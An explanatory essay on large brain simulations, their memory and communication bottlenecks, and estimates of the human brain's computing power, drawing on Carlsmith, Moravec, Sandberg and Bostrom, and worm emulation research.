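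This is why the 2025 simulation was an advance on IBM's 2006 simulation, even though it ran 32 times slower than real time and IBM's ran only 10 times slower. Arkhipov told GeekWire that simulations this detailed are often thousands of times slower than real time, even when they are much smaller. The new model's wiring also had more basis in biology. IBM had connected its groups of neurons at random, whereas the new model has 86 connected brain regions and draws on the Allen Institute's databases of cell types and connections between areas.

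The hardware had improved even more than the model. Fugaku can do 442 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about 40,000 times as many as the machine behind the 2006 run. It also took 32 seconds where the older machine took ten, so it had nearly 130,000 times as much arithmetic available for each modelled second. The number of neurons was about the same, so almost all the extra arithmetic went into detail.

The two projects also use different estimates of the size of a mouse's cortex. IBM assumed 16 million neurons, so it called its 8-million-neuron model half a cortex. Arkhipov puts the total at about 10 million, so the 2025 Fugaku model counts as a whole cortex with a similar number of neurons to IBM's half. IBM's model had 50 billion synapses, nearly twice the Fugaku model's 26 billion. The Fugaku model has about 2,900 synapses per neuron, roughly a third of the number IBM's group counted in real mouse cortex.

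Allen Institute material describes the simulated cortex as being in a resting state. Arkhipov said the model lacks plasticity, neuromodulators and detailed sensory input, among other things. He also warned that getting such a simulation to run doesn't make the model complete or accurate.

He argued that a model of a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on Fugaku, but that claim doesn't cover how fast the model would run. The machine has 7.6 million cores, so the mouse run had little more than one neuron per core. A macaque brain would have nearly 800. If computing time grew in proportion, the slowdown would rise from 32 to about 21,000. The increase would be smaller if the cores spent much of the mouse run waiting for messages.

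### The projection for JUPITER

JUPITER, at Jülich in Germany, is Europe's most powerful supercomputer, according to Forschungszentrum Jülich's *JUPITER Remains Among the Five Fastest Supercomputers*. Golosio and colleagues, several of whom work at Jülich, concluded that their software could run a network of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on it, but they had not run one. Their largest simulation used 1,024 GPUs of Leonardo, a supercomputer in Italy, and had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses. The proposed network has 87 times as many neurons and 39 times as many synapses.

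Leonardo's operators limited the size of their runs, so the researchers estimated what larger networks would need. In an ordinary simulation, each GPU builds its own share of the network without communicating with the others. The researchers could therefore start only four processes, configure them as part of a job with thousands, and have each build its share of a network whose other parts didn't exist. This measured how much memory a share would take and how long it would take to build. For networks small enough to run in full, the estimated building times were within 10% of the real ones. The estimates suggested that, with the setting that needed the least GPU memory, the simulation would still fit in memory at 4,096 nodes, or 16,384 GPUs.

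These partial runs tested whether the network would fit into memory. No neurons fired, so the runs could not measure the speed of a network that size. Extending the results to JUPITER required further extrapolation, to a machine with newer chips and nearly twice as many nodes as Leonardo.

The proposed network would also have fewer synapses per neuron than the one tested on Leonardo. Each neuron in the Leonardo runs had 11,250 inputs, while 100 trillion synapses spread over 20 billion neurons would average 5,000 each. Golosio and colleagues equate 35 trillion connections with about 10% of those in the human cortex. Their network would have as many neurons as the human cortex but, by that estimate, less than a third of its synapses.

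Press coverage left some of this out. In January 2026, Tangermann wrote in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* that the team had shown a month earlier that such a network "could be scaled up and run on JUPITER", matching the cortex's 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. The headline was more accurate because it said only that scientists were preparing a simulation.

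As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have announced the full simulation. NVIDIA's *At ISC, JUPITER Shows What Exascale Science Looks Like* presented the machine's scientific work in June 2026. The brain project it described was CytoNet, a machine-learning model that analyses the fine structure of brain tissue. The full simulation may well be feasible, but its speed is unknown.

In remarks quoted by Tangermann, Markus Diesmann, who leads the Jülich work, told New Scientist that large networks can do qualitatively different things from small ones. Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex was more doubtful in the same article, saying that researchers might make simulations of the size of a brain but not simulations of the brain. A full run at human scale could test Diesmann's claim, but it would do little to answer Nowotny's doubt because the connections would still be random.

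### Memory and messages

According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the main hardware limits on networks as large as a mammal's brain are memory capacity and the speed of the links between chips, ahead of processing power.

Golosio and colleagues found that the memory needed for very large simulations depended mainly on the number of synapses and hardly at all on the neurons themselves. On Leonardo, each GPU had 64 gigabytes of memory and held 2.53 billion synapses, or about 25 bytes per synapse, slightly more than IBM used in 2006. Golosio's team could move some of the lists that describe the wiring into the computer's ordinary memory, which left more room on the GPU but slowed the simulation.

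Lu and colleagues' GPUs had 16 gigabytes of memory each, or 224 terabytes in total. That is less than 5 bytes for each of the model's 47.8 trillion synapses, too little to record every synapse's strength, destination and history separately. At IBM's 16 bytes per synapse, the same network would need 765 terabytes. Golosio and colleagues say that the model does not store individual synapses. Like Izhikevich, the Shanghai group therefore reached human scale partly by leaving out information that a learning network would need.

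A simulation's speed depends on how quickly the machine can fetch synapse data from memory. At a firing rate of 8 hertz, a network with 100 trillion synapses has 800 trillion synaptic events per modelled second. If each event needs 25 bytes, the machine must fetch 20 petabytes for every modelled second, in small pieces scattered over thousands of chips. Each piece needs little arithmetic, so a chip that calculates faster may only spend more time waiting for data.

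Spikes must also travel between chips. In the random network on Leonardo, an average neuron had 11,250 targets spread over as many as 1,024 GPUs, or about 11 on each, so nearly every spike had to reach every GPU. To limit the traffic, Golosio and colleagues gave each GPU a stand-in for every neuron on another GPU that sends signals to it, with a list of that neuron's local targets. The sender then transmits only one short message per GPU, and the receiving GPU passes the spike on to the 11 or so neurons on the list.

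Lu and colleagues reduced congestion by arranging their GPUs in groups. Each GPU communicates directly with others in its own group, but sends signals for other groups through a "bridge" that forwards them. With 14,012 GPUs in groups of about 118, for example, each would need links to about 117 GPUs in its own group and 118 other groups, instead of to all 14,011 other GPUs. This grouping and a better allocation of neurons to GPUs together roughly halved the heaviest traffic in the system.

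Real brains should be easier to divide among chips than random networks, since most cortical connections are short. Golosio and colleagues expect more realistic wiring to reduce simulation time if the software places neighbouring neurons on the same chip. Their model of 32 visual areas in the macaque has wiring of this kind, and the standard version runs each area on its own GPU. When they ran the model on newer GPUs with four times the memory and faster links inside each node, the slowdown hardly changed because messages between nodes still limited its speed.

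These limits are unlikely to fade as chips improve, because memory and the links between chips have improved more slowly than arithmetic. Amir Gholami and colleagues, in *AI and Memory Wall* (2024), estimated that the peak arithmetic speed of server hardware had roughly tripled every two years over two decades. Memory bandwidth (the amount of data memory can deliver per second) had grown by a factor of 1.6 every two years, and the bandwidth of the links between chips by a factor of 1.4. Over twenty years, those rates multiply arithmetic speed by about 59,000, memory bandwidth by 110 and link bandwidth by 29. A twenty-year forecast that assumes brain simulations will speed up as fast as arithmetic could therefore overestimate their speed by a factor of hundreds or more.

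The record since 2009 fits this pattern, although the models differ too much for a precise comparison. IBM's faster 2009 network had 9 trillion synapses and would have run about 580 times slower than real time at an average firing rate of 7 hertz. Fifteen years later, Lu and colleagues ran five times as many synapses about nine times as fast, a combined gain of nearly 50 times. Their computer could do arithmetic about 200 times as fast as IBM's. The real progress was smaller than 50 times because the IBM network's synapses could learn.

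Wang and Aimone (2024), in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, are more optimistic about size. They estimate that Lu and colleagues simulated roughly a tenth of the brain's synapses using roughly a tenth of the speed of an exascale machine (10¹⁸ FLOP/s), and infer that today's largest computers are nearly powerful enough to model every synapse. But they also put the brain's synapses at about 10¹⁵, and the 47.8 trillion that Lu and colleagues simulated is closer to a twentieth of that. Their estimate also covers only simple neurons and synapses that do not learn. They expect that adding learning and branching neurons could greatly increase the computation needed, perhaps until the neurons take more computation to simulate than the synapses.

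### Event-driven computing and neuromorphic machines

An event-driven program can reduce the work by updating a part of the model only when a spike reaches it, instead of updating every part at every time step as a clock-driven program does. IBM's C2 simulator combined the two approaches, with clock-driven neurons and event-driven synapses.

That combination suits networks like the cortex. In the simplest models, a neuron's voltage drifts back towards its resting level along a known curve between incoming spikes, so a program can skip that interval and calculate the voltage when the next spike arrives. But a neuron with 8,000 synapses whose input neurons each fire once a second receives about eight spikes every millisecond, which leaves no quiet interval to skip. Each of its synapses, though, is idle for nearly the whole second.

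Neuromorphic computers build event-driven operation into the hardware. An ordinary computer keeps most of its data in memory chips separate from the processor and moves it back and forth. A neuromorphic chip contains many small cores, each with its own memory for the neurons and synapses it handles. When a neuron fires, its core sends a short message with the spike's address to the cores that need it. Parts of the chip that receive no messages do little work and use little power.

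Intel's Hala Point, delivered to Sandia National Laboratories in the United States in 2024, is one of the largest such machines. Its 1,152 Loihi 2 chips hold up to 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, and it uses at most 2,600 watts. Intel says it can run all those neurons 20 times faster than real time. The number of synapses matches IBM's count for a mouse's cortex, but it averages only about 110 per neuron. Matching the 200 trillion synapses of the human cortex would take around 1,560 such machines, which would have to exchange spikes with one another.

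Neuromorphic hardware puts memory closer to the processor, but it is still limited by memory and messages. Keeping synapses on the chip makes them quick to reach but limits how many there can be. Lu and colleagues think neuromorphic systems may have the potential for large-scale brain simulation, but that they still face a shortage of hardware and struggle with uneven, long-range connections. Wang and Aimone, who both work at Sandia, see a stronger case for neuromorphic systems as models become more varied, since GPUs work best when doing the same calculation on many similar items at once.

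### Why slowdown matters for learning

A slow simulation is good enough for many scientific purposes. A researcher who wants to see how a seizure begins may need only a few seconds of activity, and a simulation that runs 32 times slower than real time takes just over five minutes to simulate ten seconds.

Learning takes much longer to simulate. At a slowdown of 32, one year of experience takes 32 years. Lu and colleagues' network, at its quietest firing rate, would need 650 years to simulate ten years of experience, and the K computer's network would need 24,000 years. Giving a model twenty years of experience in one year would require running it 20 times faster than real time, which is 1,300 times faster than Lu and colleagues' network runs. Neurons signal within milliseconds, but learning typically takes seconds, or months when it involves new neurons or rebuilt synapses, and many neurological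 conditions develop over weeks or months. Wang and Aimone therefore argue that simulations should ideally run much faster than real time.

These figures also don't include the computation needed for learning, because the synapses in the Fugaku and Shanghai models don't change. In IBM's simulation of the whole mouse cortex, the learning rule more than doubled the computing time.

Adding processors speeds up a simulation only up to a point. Events in a brain happen in order, and the computer can't calculate what a neuron does next until it has calculated which spikes have reached it. The Shanghai model advances in steps of one millisecond and takes about 65 milliseconds to compute each one. Running it 20 times faster than real time would leave 50 microseconds per step, in which thousands of chips would have to update their neurons, exchange spikes and wait for the slowest chip to finish. Spreading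 the network over more chips reduces the calculation on each chip but increases the number of others it has to exchange messages with.

Machine learning can avoid much of this delay. Developers often train a network by making many copies, giving each copy different examples, and combining the corrections, so a thousand copies can work through a thousand batches of text at once. A thousand copies of a simulated brain could also live through a thousand different days at once. But each would end up with its own memories and synaptic changes, and neuroscience has no established way to combine what they learned into one brain.

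If a brain model runs slower than real time, researchers would also have to simulate its body and surroundings and run them at the same reduced speed. With a model running 32 times slower than real time, a person speaking to it would have to stretch a two-second sentence over more than a minute, and a ball thrown to a robot it controlled would land long before the model had processed the sight of it.

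## Estimates of the brain's computing power

IBM's group extrapolated from its own simulations to estimate how large a computer it would need to simulate a human-sized cortex, so its figures reflect its method more than the brain itself. Researchers have mostly estimated the brain's own computing power from its cells, its energy use, or the tasks it performs.

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, compared four such methods in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). After consulting more than 30 experts, he thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain. He gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. Both judgements assume the right software, which he warned may be very hard to create.

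He was looking for an amount of computing power that is enough, which may be far more than the minimum. He compared this to counting the bricks in an old bridge. That many bricks are enough to get people across the river, but a cleverer design might use fewer.

### From the retina to the whole brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec started with the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because its job is unusually well understood. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, reasoned as follows:

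1. About a million nerve fibres carry the retina's output to the brain. Each reports edges or movement in its own small patch of the image.
2. The retina processes about ten images per second, so it makes 10 million of these detections per second.
3. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for one detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions per second.
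4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

An instruction is one step of a program, and for estimates this rough it is close enough to a FLOP.

The last step is the weakest, because the answer depends on how one measures size. Moravec recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he had earlier scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10¹³. Estimates of the retina's weight also differ. Moravec used 0.02 grams, but another source that Carlsmith cites gives 0.4 grams, which would make the brain less than 4,000 times as heavy as the retina. Scaling by synapses gives a factor of 100,000 to a million. Depending on these choices, Moravec's billion instructions become 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. Moravec defended scaling by size because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Anders Sandberg preferred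 to count neurons because the retina and the brain are built so differently.

The third step leaves out some of what the retina does, such as anticipating the path of moving objects, adapting to light and darkness, and signaling when an expected flash fails to appear. Two research groups have since trained artificial networks to predict the retina's output spikes, one using salamander cells and the other primate cells. Carlsmith estimates that running such networks for a whole human retina would take 10¹³ or 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which is 10,000 to 100,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaled up to the brain, these estimates give 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

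Carlsmith put little weight on these higher figures because nobody had shown that the networks needed to be so large, and it was unclear how much of one network many cells could share. The salamander network would need about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to handle a black-and-white patch of 50 by 50 pixels. An image classifier can sort ten larger colour pictures a second into 1,000 categories with about half as much arithmetic. The retina networks need so much computation partly because they have to reproduce a cell's spikes, whereas Moravec's estimate only required detecting the edges and movements that the spikes signal.

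### Counting synapses and spikes

The most common method counts the signals that cross synapses and assigns some arithmetic to each:

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike at each synapse.

The low and high columns below use Carlsmith's ranges. The middle column gives the geometric mean of each range, which is as many times larger than the low value as it is smaller than the high one.

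| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 10¹⁴ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Average firing rate | 0.1 Hz | 0.3 Hz | 1 Hz |
| FLOP per spike at each synapse | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Result, in FLOP/s | 10¹³ | about 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁷ |

The number of FLOP per spike affects the result most, by a factor of 100, while the other two inputs each change it by a factor of ten. One FLOP is enough if a spike only adds the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. But a real synapse's effect rises and fades over several milliseconds, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP to model that. Carlsmith's figure of 100 FLOP covers this and leaves some room for other complications.

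Much of the disagreement between older estimates comes from different assumptions about the firing rate. Ray Kurzweil assumed in 1999 that each of 100 trillion connections performs 200 calculations per second, for a total of 2 × 10¹⁶. The brain's energy supply makes such high rates implausible. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that neurons in the cortex have enough energy to fire only about 0.16 times per second on average, and that an average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. If the true average is instead 10 times per second, the high estimate rises to 10¹⁸.

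Published counts of this kind range from about 10¹² to 10¹⁷. Their rough agreement is weak support for the method, because nearly all of them use the same formula with different inputs and would share any error in it.

The formula also assumes that a synapse needs no arithmetic between spikes, and this assumption affects the answer more than any input in the table. A program that updated every synapse every millisecond would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, even at one FLOP per update. IBM's C2 simulator avoided this computation by updating synapses only when spikes arrived. Carlsmith thinks it can be avoided for a brain too, as long as nothing important changes at the synapse between spikes.

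Neurons add to the computation required, because a model usually has to check at every time step whether each one fires. For 100 billion neurons, a very simple rule applied every 10 milliseconds takes 10¹³ FLOP/s. The equations IBM used take about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, based on Izhikevich's estimate of 13 FLOP per neuron per millisecond. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which describe how ion channels open and close, take about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin-Huxley equations are more than the task requires, and suspects that most computational neuroscientists with a view would agree.

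He allows up to 100 FLOP per spike for learning, which keeps his overall range at 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, but he calls learning one of the largest uncertainties. He expects other kinds of signalling to add little. Many chemical signals spread slowly and reach whole groups of cells at once, so there are fewer separate messages to calculate. The brain has about as many non-neuronal cells as neurons, and these may also process information, but by one estimate each uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron.

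### How the level of detail changes the answer

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates cover a far wider range because they are for emulating a brain at different levels of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom multiplied the number of parts in the model by the operations each part needs per time step and by the number of time steps per second. A more detailed model has more parts and usually needs shorter time steps.

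| What the model follows | FLOP/s for a human brain |
|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes of individual neurons | 10¹⁸ |
| Voltages and ion channels along each neuron's branches | 10²² |
| Concentrations of chemicals in the cells | 10²⁵ |
| States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ |
| How those complexes are distributed in space | 10³⁰ |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

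The range is sometimes given as 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰, which leaves out the last row. The figures are very rough. Carlsmith points out that the second row doesn't follow from the method used in the rest of the table, since 10¹⁵ synapses, 10 FLOP per update and 1,000 steps per second would give 10¹⁹. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, most participants expected that a successful emulation would need a level of detail between spiking neurons and cell chemistry, or 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Most people who attend such a workshop are already interested in the idea, so their views may not be typical of neuroscientists.

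A modest increase in detail adds much less computation than these jumps. Suppose a modeller starts with Izhikevich's point neurons and the middle column of the counting table, for a total of about 2.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The modeller then gives each neuron five compartments, each requiring as much computation as a point neuron, and adds short-term plasticity, a change in synaptic strength that fades within seconds. The neurons now require 6.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If the plasticity adds 10 FLOP per spike, the synapses require 2 × 10¹⁵. The total rises to about 8.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, less than four times the original.

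Choosing between the rows requires knowing which details matter, and Zanichelli and colleagues still described that as a central unresolved question in 2025.

### The single-neuron study

Carlsmith thinks the largest uncertainty about how much computation it takes to determine when a neuron fires is what happens in its dendrites, the branches that receive most of its input. In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London investigated this by training an artificial network to imitate one neuron. Carlsmith discusses an earlier preprint of the paper.

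Researchers trained an artificial neural network to imitate a detailed computer model of a large neuron from the cortex. They used a model because nobody can control and record all the inputs to a living neuron. They fed the model random spikes through 1,278 synapses. The network received the same spikes and had to predict, for each millisecond, the model's voltage and whether it would fire. In the study's preprint, a network with seven layers of 128 units predicted the spikes almost perfectly and explained 94.6% of the variation in voltage.

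The difficulty came mainly from NMDA receptors, a type of synaptic channel that opens fully only when the surrounding membrane is already active. This lets nearby synapses strengthen one another's effects. When the researchers removed these receptors from the cell model, a much smaller network with one hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

Carlsmith calculated how much computation the larger network needs. Its first layer combines 1,278 inputs over 35 time steps in each of 128 units, which takes about 5.7 million multiplications and as many additions. The other six layers together need about 3.4 million of each. Repeating this every millisecond takes roughly 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, so simulating 100 billion neurons this way would take 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, which is 20,000 times the upper end of his counting estimate.

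The preprint described the size of the network as an upper limit, because a smaller one might do as well. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2024), Aaron Spieler and colleagues matched the same cell model with about 8,000 adjustable numbers instead of millions, by building slowly fading memory into the artificial neuron. If a computer used each of those numbers once per millisecond, at two FLOP each, a brain of such neurons would take about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. This is a thousand times less than the first network implied, though still above Carlsmith's range.

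Others doubt that dendrites add so much computation. Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, argued that their shape limits how much they add. In Carlsmith's illustration, a point neuron with 1,000 inputs needs 1,000 additions and perhaps 10 FLOP for its firing rule, for a total of 1,010. If the inputs arrive on ten branches, each with its own 10-FLOP rule, the total is 1,120. The branches let the neuron perform more complex computations with only 11% more arithmetic. Because they form a tree, there can't be more junctions than inputs, which limits the added computation.

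This argument works best if the model already updates every input at every time step. If synapses need arithmetic only when spikes arrive but each branch needs it every millisecond, adding hundreds of branches could require hundreds of times as much arithmetic. Shaul Druckmann, one of the neuroscientists Carlsmith consulted, was not persuaded that the branches add little computation.

Even if predicting a neuron takes a large network, the neuron may not be able to do everything the network can. Carlsmith remarks that predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, but a hurricane can't do a supercomputer's other work. Beniaguev and his colleagues proposed a direct test: teaching a real cortical neuron a task such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that single neurons do a great deal of useful computing. The AI researcher Paul Christiano told Carlsmith he was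 very sceptical that one neuron could do such a task.

### The cost of a mechanism and the cost of a task

The seven-layer network ran about 2,000 times faster than the cell model it imitated. Both produced nearly the same outputs from nearly the same inputs, but the cell model also calculated the currents in every branch.

The same gap exists for an electronic circuit. A circuit that adds two eight-bit numbers contains about 240 transistors. A transistor-by-transistor simulation repeatedly calculates the voltages and currents in each one as the signal passes through. At ten FLOP per transistor per time step and 100 time steps, simulating one sum would take 240,000 FLOP, whereas a computer can add the two numbers directly in one operation.

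Carlsmith's example of a whole chip is the V100, a graphics processor that Nvidia introduced in 2017. It has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and runs at about 10⁹ cycles per second. Someone who didn't know how it worked might assume one FLOP per transistor per cycle and conclude that matching it takes 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The V100 can actually perform about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. Programmers have actually simulated every transistor of the 6502, a processor from 1970s home computers that ran at about a million cycles per second. The simulation ran at about 1,000 cycles per second on a computer running at about a billion, so each simulated cycle took a million real ones. Ordinary emulators of the 6502 reproduce only the effect of each instruction and easily run old games at full speed.

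The computing power needed to simulate a brain's mechanism is a poor guide to the power needed to do what the brain does. Counting synapses and spikes may be like counting a computer's transistors. Large groups of neurons often seem to carry the same information, perhaps because single neurons are unreliable. By one estimate, about ten variables can describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons. A machine with reliable parts might not need this redundancy. Moravec tried to estimate the power needed to do what the brain does, rating animals and machines by the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic their behaviour.

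Nobody knows how large the saving would be for a brain. An engineer can replace an adding circuit with one operation because she knows it adds, but the purpose of most brain circuits is unknown. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording showed in 2017 how hard it can be to find out. They applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502 chip, in which they could observe and alter every transistor. They found patterns in the data but could not produce a meaningful description of how the chip processes information. A mechanism count can also be too low if the model leaves out something the brain needs for the task.

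### Comparison with artificial networks

Another way to estimate the brain's computing power is to take an artificial network that does a job the brain also does, count the operations it uses, and divide by the fraction of the brain that does that job. Carlsmith applied this method to vision. EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier from 2019, uses about 10⁹ FLOP to classify a picture. The correct label is among its top five labels about 95% of the time, roughly the human rate on the same test. At ten pictures per second, it needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.

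This method gives an estimate of 10¹³ FLOP/s for the whole brain if a thousandth of it does the same job, or 10¹⁶ if only a millionth does. Some evidence suggests that the brain and the networks process images in similar ways. Networks trained only to label pictures can predict about half of the explainable variation in how neurons in a monkey's visual cortex respond to images.

But the visual cortex does much more than label pictures, so it is hard to estimate how much of it is used for that task. People also use vision to judge distances, plan movements and notice danger, none of which the classifier attempts. In recordings from 307 neurons in monkeys' primary visual cortex, the picture on the screen explained more than 15% of the variation in firing for only about half of the neurons. In mice, neurons that respond to pictures also respond to the animal's own movements.

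K. Eric Drexler applied the method to networks for image recognition, speech recognition and translation, and concluded in 2019 that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s probably equals or exceeds the brain's capacity. Carlsmith is more cautious and treats the results for vision as weak evidence that his range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s isn't much too low.

### Limits from energy and communication

By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At body temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain uses about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. In 2016 Sandberg published a limit of 1.6 × 10²² bits per second, using a somewhat smaller value for the minimum energy. If each FLOP corresponds to at least ten erased bits, the limit of 7 × 10²¹ bits per second is equivalent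 to less than 10²¹ FLOP/s, the level Carlsmith thinks the brain's tasks are unlikely to require.

He doesn't consider the argument conclusive. Landauer's principle applies only to erasing information, and a computer can in principle avoid much of that erasure. The principle also limits what the brain itself does, which may differ from what a digital computer must do to imitate it. For example, a soap film settles into a curved shape using almost no energy, but calculating that shape can take a computer a great many operations.

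The brain probably operates far from the physical limit on efficiency. Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that synapses and cells use 100,000 to 100 million times the thermodynamic minimum energy per bit. At that efficiency, 20 watts would support roughly 5 × 10¹³ to 5 × 10¹⁶ bits per second. Bits and FLOPs aren't equivalent, but these figures are much closer to the counting method's results than to the physical limit.

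The research group AI Impacts based its estimate on communication within the brain. It estimated that spikes cross between 1.8 × 10¹³ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ connections each second. Computer scientists use a similar measure for supercomputers, counting how many links in a large network they can follow per second. The few machines AI Impacts compared followed about 1.7 billion links per second for every 10¹² FLOP/s of computing power. If the brain had the same ratio, its computing power would be about 10¹⁶ to 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. But designers choose how much of a machine to devote to communication, and there is no particular reason for evolution to have produced the same balance. Carlsmith included the method mainly to encourage more work on it.

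Some of the experts he consulted made a different argument, based on how much information neurons communicate. A neuron might receive 10,000 to 100,000 bits per second and send out about ten, which suggests that it does something fairly simple with them. The same reasoning could apply to a whole person. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025) that human behaviour conveys only about 10 bits per second, while the senses take in about a billion. But a calculation with small inputs and outputs can still be large. Finding the two prime factors of one number of about 800 bits took the equivalent of 900 years on a single processor core. Neurons presumably don't factor large numbers, but we would need some further reason to think their work is easy.

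### Current hardware and the choice of unit

Nvidia's B200, an AI chip announced in 2024, can do about 2.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. That is more than twice what Carlsmith thinks is probably enough for a human brain, and about 45 of the chips would reach the top of his main range. JUPITER, the German supercomputer proposed for a cortex-sized simulation, has about 24,000 slightly older chips, which together do about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s at the same precision. More than 80 such machines would be needed to run Beniaguev's original network for every neuron in the brain, and about 400 to reach Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for simulating voltages and ion channels.

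If Carlsmith's best guess is right, computers have had enough computing power to perform the brain's tasks for several years. Ten of the V100s he priced in 2020, at about $10,000 each, would have been enough. This counts against using brain-sized simulations as a milestone, since a machine could have the computing power for the brain's tasks long before it could simulate the brain's cells. The comparison covers only running a finished system, not training it. The image classifier ResNet-152, for example, takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train.

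Some critics object that FLOP/s is the wrong unit because the brain has no central clock and doesn't do floating-point arithmetic. The brain may also get some results directly from physical effects, with almost no extra work. Sarpeshkar has pointed out that two electric currents flowing into the same wire add up on their own, whereas a digital circuit needs 240 transistors to do the addition. A brain that relied heavily on such effects could run on little energy but take a great deal of computation to imitate digitally.

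Carlsmith replies that his estimates assume only that enough FLOPs could produce the same outputs as the brain from the same inputs, not that the brain does anything resembling a FLOP. He also rejects the idea of a single number that is "equivalent" to the brain, because the number depends on how closely a machine has to copy the brain's methods. Standard FLOPs use 32-bit numbers, but synapses and voltages seem to vary in steps that fewer than eight bits could describe, so lower-precision operations might be enough.

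He accepts the objection's point about memory and data movement. His figures assume that a machine has enough memory and bandwidth to keep its arithmetic units busy, and he warns against using FLOP/s alone to decide whether a particular computer could match a brain. One B200 can reach his best guess in FLOP/s, but storing 10¹⁴ synaptic strengths at one byte each would fill the memory of more than 500 B200s.

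## What a simulation needs before it behaves like the animal

A computer with enough processing power and memory to simulate a brain still needs a program. For an emulation, that program has to come from measurements of a real nervous system. Zanichelli and colleagues describe three required inputs: the wiring, recordings of activity, and the properties of each cell and synapse.

To map the wiring, researchers preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph the slices with an electron microscope and trace each neuron from one slice to the next. They need a living animal to record when neurons fire and what the animal is doing at the time. Electron microscope images show very little about the properties of the cells and synapses, such as how easily a neuron fires, which chemicals it releases, and how strongly each synapse excites or inhibits the next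 cell.

Small animals are a good test of how much these inputs matter, because simulating their brains takes little computing. Izhikevich's equations take an estimated 13 FLOP per neuron per millisecond, so simulating the roundworm's 300 neurons would take about 4 million FLOP/s. A desktop computer could do that in the 1990s. Researchers still have not finished emulating the worm, so hardware is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

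### Why a wiring map isn't enough

Suppose neuron A connects to neurons B and C, and B also connects to C. A wiring map shows these three connections but not their strengths. A researcher records all three cells and finds that B is always twice as active as A, and C four times as active. If C simply adds up its inputs, then

C = dA + bB,

where d is the strength of the connection from A and b the strength of the connection from B. Since B always equals 2A, the recordings show only that d + 2b = 4. Strengths of d = 4 and b = 0 fit perfectly, and so do d = 2 and b = 1. So do d = 6 and b = −1, in which case B inhibits C. Recording for longer doesn't help. The researcher has to intervene, for example by activating B without changing A, and see whether C becomes more active, less active or neither.

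In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated about 20 million versions of a three-cell model of a circuit that produces a rhythm in a lobster's stomach. The versions differed in the strengths of their synapses and the mix of ion channels in their cells. About 450,000 produced a rhythm that matched recordings from real animals, even though these settings varied widely among them.

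A brain has far more unknown quantities than a three-cell circuit. Researchers also rarely have wiring and activity data from the same animal, and when they do, the wiring map often lacks the molecular information needed to set the connection strengths.

### The worm

John White and colleagues published the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986, after about 15 years of work. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections to muscles and 600 gap junctions, where two neurons touch and pass current directly. They had to combine images from five worms. Researchers have since made about ten more maps from individual animals, more than for any other species.

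The other inputs have been much harder to get. To measure a worm neuron's voltage precisely, researchers have to cut the animal open and hold it still, and they can record only one or a few cells at a time. They can watch more cells by adding a protein that glows when a neuron is active. In 2023, Atanas and colleagues used this method to record about 150 head neurons in some 60 freely moving worms, taking 1.7 measurements a second in 16-minute sessions. A worm lives for about two weeks, so each session covered less than a thousandth of its life.

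In another 2023 study, Randi and colleagues made the kind of intervention needed in the three-neuron example. They activated worm neurons one at a time with light and measured how signals spread to the others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often took routes that the wiring map didn't predict. One reason is that neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they have no synapse with. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, small proteins that carry such signals and act over seconds to hours.

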